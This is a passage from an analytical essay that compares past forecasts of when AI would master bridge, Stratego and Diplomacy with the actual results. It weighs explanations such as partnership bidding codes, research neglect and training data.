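| Bridge | Whittaker, 1998: programs soon overtake the best declarers | No year | NooK, 2022 | Declarer play in one contract, against robots | Cannot be scored |
| Bridge | Van den Herik and colleagues, 2000: "grand master" | 2010 | Jack, 2005 | Close to strong Dutch pairs | None, if beating most players is enough |
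| Bridge | Gold Coast bulletin, 2017: a program beats the best players | Before 2037 | None yet | Not met | Still open |
| Stratego | Players, as Gravon's owner recalled in 2022: no program will compete with people | Never | DeepNash, 2022 | Third in a website's ranking | Wrong, but known only second-hand |
| Stratego | Blogger, 2017: programs will learn faster than people | No year | Ataraxos, 2025 | Beat the best players | Cannot be scored |
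| Diplomacy | Brown, 2019: success will take a decade | 2029 | CICERO, 2022 | Better than most players in a blitz league | About seven years too late |
| Diplomacy | Bachrach, 2021: "early days" | No year | CICERO, 2022 | As above | Cannot be scored |
| Diplomacy | Kokotajlo, 2021: as good as human experts | 2025 | CICERO, 2022 | As above | About three years too late |
| Diplomacy | Metaculus, 2025: superhuman | November 2026 | None known | Not met | The date passed nine days ago |

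We can learn very little about the forecasters from the last row. Their median date was November 2026, so they thought the event about as likely to happen after that date as before it. They gave it a 25% chance of happening by September 2025 and a 75% chance by September 2028.

### The order people expected

Nobody seems to have ranked bridge, Stratego and Diplomacy against one another before the results came in. The existing rankings compare bridge with chess, Go and other board games.

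In *Which games will survive?* (1991), Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg predicted that in 2000 Go programs would still be amateurs on the full-size board and bridge programs would rank higher. In 2000, van den Herik's group predicted that by 2010 bridge programs would be grand masters and Go programs would be amateurs. On the definition in the slides, they were right about both games. The bridge program Jack had nearly matched strong Dutch pairs in 2005, and Hsu puts the Go programs of 2010 at the lowest of the amateur dan grades, the ranks for good club players. The forecasters had the order right for 2010, but Go programs reached the top first. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, while bridge programs have still not beaten the best players.

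*The Present and the Future*, an undated teaching slide from after Deep Blue's win at chess, lists three "harder games". Go has a huge number of possible moves, bridge has uncertainty, and the computer game Civilization has both. The slide does not rank Go against bridge. But if the two difficulties add up, Stratego should have taken AI longer than bridge, because its games are much longer and it hides far more information. Instead, AI succeeded at Stratego first.

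Surveys of AI researchers do not cover the three games. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, who each gave forecasts for a few of 32 milestones. Several of the milestones were games, but none was bridge, Stratego or Diplomacy. The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) and the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) also omit all three.

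The 2016 answers show roughly what researchers thought of hidden information. The researchers gave even odds that a program would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker within 3.6 years. The equivalent figure was six years for StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see all of the enemy's forces, and 17.6 years for beating the best Go players after no more practice games than a human plays. So they expected hidden information to be a fairly short-lived obstacle, and were much more doubtful that a program could learn from as little practice as a person.

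AI beat top poker professionals slightly earlier than forecast. The 2016 figure was the beginning of 2020, and Pluribus beat them in July 2019. Zhang and colleagues combined the same answers differently and got the middle of 2021. For outplaying professional testers on a whole set of Atari video games, the original analysis gave early 2025 and the later one late 2033. A DeepMind program did it in 2020, so the researchers' forecast was too late by either five years or more than 13, depending on which analysis is used. Kokotajlo's error on Diplomacy was smaller, at three years.

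Researchers did not underestimate AI overall, either. According to the later calculation, their 2016 answers implied that about four of the milestones would be met by the start of 2022. Two were, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The actual order of success in the three games depends on what counts as success.

| Game | First human-level result | First superhuman result |
|---|---|---|
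| Bridge | 2005, against strong Dutch pairs | None shown |
| Stratego | 2022, against ranked players on Gravon | 2025 |
| Diplomacy with talks | 2022, in an anonymous blitz league | None shown |

By the looser standard of human-level play, bridge came first by 17 years, roughly as the old rankings suggested. The surprise is that Stratego programs then went from human-level to superhuman in three years, while no one has shown that bridge programs have become superhuman in the 21 years since they reached human level.

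### Judging by what people find hard

People may have assumed that whatever a human expert finds difficult or mysterious will be difficult for a computer too. David Levy, whose paper gave GIB its basic method, came close to admitting this about Go. For years he had told people that a Go program would not reach world-champion level until about 2035. He explained why he had been wrong in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, written a month before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

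One of Levy's reasons was the number of possible moves, 361 at the start of a Go game against 20 in chess. The other was that strong Go players often cannot say why a move is good. They talk about a position having "better shape", which other strong players understand but a programmer can't use. Levy had concluded that programmers who could not get knowledge out of the experts would make slow progress. AlphaGo learned from the masters' games, so the masters did not have to explain their moves.

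Levy had forecast chess well. In 1968, when he was the Scottish chess champion, he bet £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. He later predicted that a program would first beat a reigning world champion in 1997, and Deep Blue did so that year. His Go forecast was 19 years out because it relied on an assumption that was reasonable for chess, where programmers wrote much of the experts' knowledge into their programs.

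Stratego fits this explanation well. Researchers at Maastricht attributed people's wins to bluffing, which mainly requires choosing the right probabilities, even though it feels like a matter of nerve.

Bridge fits less well because its dated forecasts were too early, though the same mistake could still be behind some of them. At a 1998 contest, GIB did well on declarer problems that defeat most champions, and a program that can do that looks nearly finished. Bidding looks easier because beginners start learning it at their first lesson. Ginsberg repeated Martel's date of 2003 after the contest, when GIB's bidding was still below expert standard. But Martel had chosen that date a year before the contest, so GIB's result can't have been his reason.

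Other specialists did consider what was hard for a computer. Whittaker expected bidding and deception to hold programs back. Bundy told Arthur that bridge programs in 1996 were about where chess programs had been in the early 1970s. Chess programs took about 25 more years to beat the world champion, and 25 years was the middle of the range Bundy gave for bridge. He may have based his forecast on that comparison. If so, he wrongly assumed that bridge programs would improve at the same speed as chess programs had.

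Bundy expected programs to think somewhat as people do. His group's program planned with human concepts such as the finesse, an attempt to win a trick with a card that is not the highest one left, and ignored the details of the small cards. The programs that went on to win championships relied much more on calculating with individual cards. His mistake about the method did little harm to his forecast, which was still the least inaccurate of those that named a date for a champion bridge program.

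### The arrival of language models

CICERO needed a language model to talk to people, and in 2019 few expected such models to improve as fast as they did. Researchers' forecasts about AI writing changed quickly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds of an AI-written New York Times bestseller by 2059. A similar group surveyed in 2019 gave even odds by 2034. Zhang and colleagues think new language models may have caused the change. Noam Brown began work on Diplomacy in 2019, so his ten-year estimate may have reflected the older view.

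Kokotajlo foresaw language models in his 2021 story but still predicted success at Diplomacy three years too late. He overestimated how much the game would require, since CICERO succeeded with a small model and records of old games.

Better planning also mattered, since Diplodocus scored about as well in silent games as CICERO did in games where players could talk. The new planning methods and language models appeared within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from the date of CICERO's success which advance people had failed to foresee.

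The explanation covers only Diplomacy, because DeepNash and Ataraxos learned Stratego without a language model. The networks that learned to bid at bridge did not use one either.

### Money and attention

Levy also said he was wrong about Go because he had not allowed for the possibility that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, "would decide to set his sights on computer Go". A forecaster who considers only a game's difficulty overlooks whether anyone capable will work on it.

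In the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the organisers told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues asked when somebody would achieve the task and make it public. A neglected game can meet the first definition for years without meeting the second. Superhuman bridge may be in that position now, but nobody can tell until a strong team tries.

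Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, is a similar case. Researchers expected a program to beat the best humans at it sooner than they expected any other milestone in the 2016 and 2019 surveys, but no program had done so by 2022. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perhaps no large organisation had tried, since university teams with modest computing power won the annual contest in most years. The contest's organisers thought the task was not yet feasible because the usual learning methods suited it badly. Either explanation could also apply to bridge.

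Small teams have done most of the work on bridge. Ginsberg was a university researcher, one programmer wrote WBridge5, and NukkAI is a small company compared with Google or Meta. DeepMind took up Stratego and Meta took up Diplomacy, and each had a human-level program within a few years.

Money alone is a poor explanation, though. Ataraxos beat top players after training that cost less than $8,000, while DeepNash cost millions of dollars to train and lost to most of the top players it met. Bridge also had a large financial incentive long before the other two games did. Mahmood's million-pound prize prompted Levy's paper, but no big laboratory tried to win it.

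Expert attention is harder to rule out. The Ataraxos team saved on computing, but its members knew a great deal about games with hidden information. Gabriele Farina, the senior member, also worked on CICERO, and Noam Brown came to Diplomacy from poker. A small group of specialists has moved from game to game, and AI may lag at a game simply because they haven't chosen it. But researchers prefer problems they think they can solve, so bridge could have been neglected partly because it is difficult.

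### Simulators and records of human play

A program can learn by playing enormous numbers of games quickly or by studying games that people have played. Programs could learn Stratego the first way and Diplomacy the second, from an online archive of games and messages. On this view, programs succeeded at the two games once somebody used the method available for each.

Bridge has had both for years, which is strong evidence against the simple form of the explanation. A double-dummy solver can score millions of deals, and Bridge Base Online has records of hundreds of millions of deals its members have played.

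The quality of the training data could matter more than the amount. Double-dummy scores leave out the uncertainty that makes bridge difficult. Records of bridge games mix many bidding systems, and an opening bid of two clubs can show a very strong hand in one system and a modest hand in another. A network that imitates all these players could learn an average of their systems that no partnership uses. This is less of a problem in Diplomacy, where players who write to each other in English mean roughly the same thing by "support me into Belgium".

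Kita and colleagues avoided this by first training their network to copy a single program that used a single bidding system, which helped more than extra self-play. So a bridge program seems to need a consistent set of examples.

### Easier tests

Some of the apparent errors depend on how success is judged. For Diplomacy, neither Kokotajlo nor Brown defined the standard an AI had to meet. Kokotajlo wrote that AIs would play "as well as human experts", and gave the date as 2025. If a good result in an anonymous blitz league counts, that date was three years too late. If AIs had to match leading players in full-length games, it was too early, because no program is known to have done so. Brown's forecast would then still be open, with three years to run.

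The same thing happened with poker. The milestone in the 2016 survey was playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. Zhang and colleagues counted it as met when Pluribus beat professionals at a six-player table. That is a reasonable judgement, but Pluribus did not enter the tournament, which has thousands of players whose chip stacks grow and shrink. Grace and colleagues asked the poker question again in the 2023 survey because they had decided to repeat every old task, whether or not they thought it had been achieved.

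Reports on computer games have long applied loose standards. Science News (1997) introduced a display of programs for seven games, including bridge and Go, by saying that computers played them "at or near the championship level". That was far too generous, since the teaching slide from about the same period calls computers "terrible" at Go, and Hamman had been just as dismissive of bridge programs.

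But easier tests can't explain why bridge came last. By a looser standard, bridge looks more advanced, since Jack could already beat most human players in 2005. Easier tests don't explain the Stratego result either, because Ataraxos passed about as hard a test as anyone could arrange. They best explain the Diplomacy result, where they could account for all of the surprise.

### What holds bridge back

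Comparing DeepNash with Ataraxos helps to separate the explanations, because both learned Stratego by self-play and differed mainly in the size of their learning steps and their search during play. No forecaster listed either of these as an obstacle in 2022. Forecasters would have had to anticipate a better method, which is hard to do from the outside.

Bridge and Stratego can both be simulated quickly, and Stratego hides far more information, so neither simulation speed nor the amount of hidden information can explain why AI has lagged at bridge. The remaining explanations are that bridge partners need a shared code to communicate, that they must explain it to their opponents, and that researchers have neglected the game.

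Comparing the parts of bridge is more useful, because the same small teams worked on all of them, so neglect of the game doesn't explain a gap between them. In the 1990s programs already played the cards better as declarer than they bid or defended, and this was still true 20 years later. Bidding and defence depend on coded messages between partners, which a declarer doesn't need because they control both hands. The gap is good evidence that partnership is an obstacle for programs, but it isn't conclusive, because the double-dummy method also works best for declarer play.

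Recent work on bidding partly supports the opposite view. Within a few years, a handful of research groups trained networks that bid much better than WBridge5, and none is known to have spent close to DeepNash's budget. Nobody has since combined such a network with first-rate card play and entered the result against champions. The most natural explanation is that researchers have neglected bridge.

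The disclosure rule is the hardest to assess, because no one has tested it separately. One test would be to have two copies of a program play a leading pair twice, first with a private code and then with a system that the opponents have studied. If the program won only with the private code, the rule would be the main obstacle. If it lost both times, its bidding or card play would not be good enough yet.

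On present evidence, bridge bidding was slow to improve because partners need a shared code. Nobody has found out how much of the difficulty is left, probably because of neglect. The evidence for neglect is weaker, because it rests on nobody having tried.

### Limits of the forecast record

The table of forecasts is short and unrepresentative. Brown's ten-year estimate and the opinions of the Stratego players on Gravon were recalled after the AI systems had succeeded, when surprise at the results made earlier doubts worth repeating. People who had expected success at about the time it came had less reason to mention it, and journalists had less reason to ask them.

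The old lists of board-game forecasts suggest what a fuller record would look like, because researchers wrote them in advance and included both easy and hard games. In 1990 Allis and colleagues expected researchers to have solved five games by 2000, meaning that a computer could work out the result of perfect play. Two of them, Connect Four and a three-dimensional version of noughts and crosses, were already solved. Researchers solved nine men's morris and the five-in-a-row game Go-Moku in 1995, and the African counting game awari in 2002. Allis and colleagues also expected chess programs to equal the world champion by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

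The forecasts for 2010 were nearly as accurate. Van den Herik's group expected solutions to awari, checkers and Othello. Researchers solved awari in 2002 and checkers in 2007, but Hsu reports an Othello solution only for a small board of 36 squares. Few people mention these forecasts, because events that happen roughly when expected are less interesting to retell. Someone who knew only about Go, Stratego and Diplomacy would therefore underestimate how accurate forecasters were.

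These lists have their own limits. Most of their forecasts covered ten years, which is easier than Bundy's 30, and researchers had already worked steadily on nearly all the games they were expected to solve. None of those games has information hidden from the players, so success in predicting them is weak evidence about forecasts for games with private cards or private conversations.

A more basic problem is that there are only three games to test five explanations, and the games differ in many ways at once. Bridge has partners, a long auction and a disclosure rule, and no large laboratory has backed work on it. Almost any of these differences can be made to explain the order of success when the only comparisons are Stratego and Diplomacy. A well-funded team working on a partnership game with a long auction would be a better test than another collection of old forecasts, but bridge is the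 obvious candidate and still has no such team.
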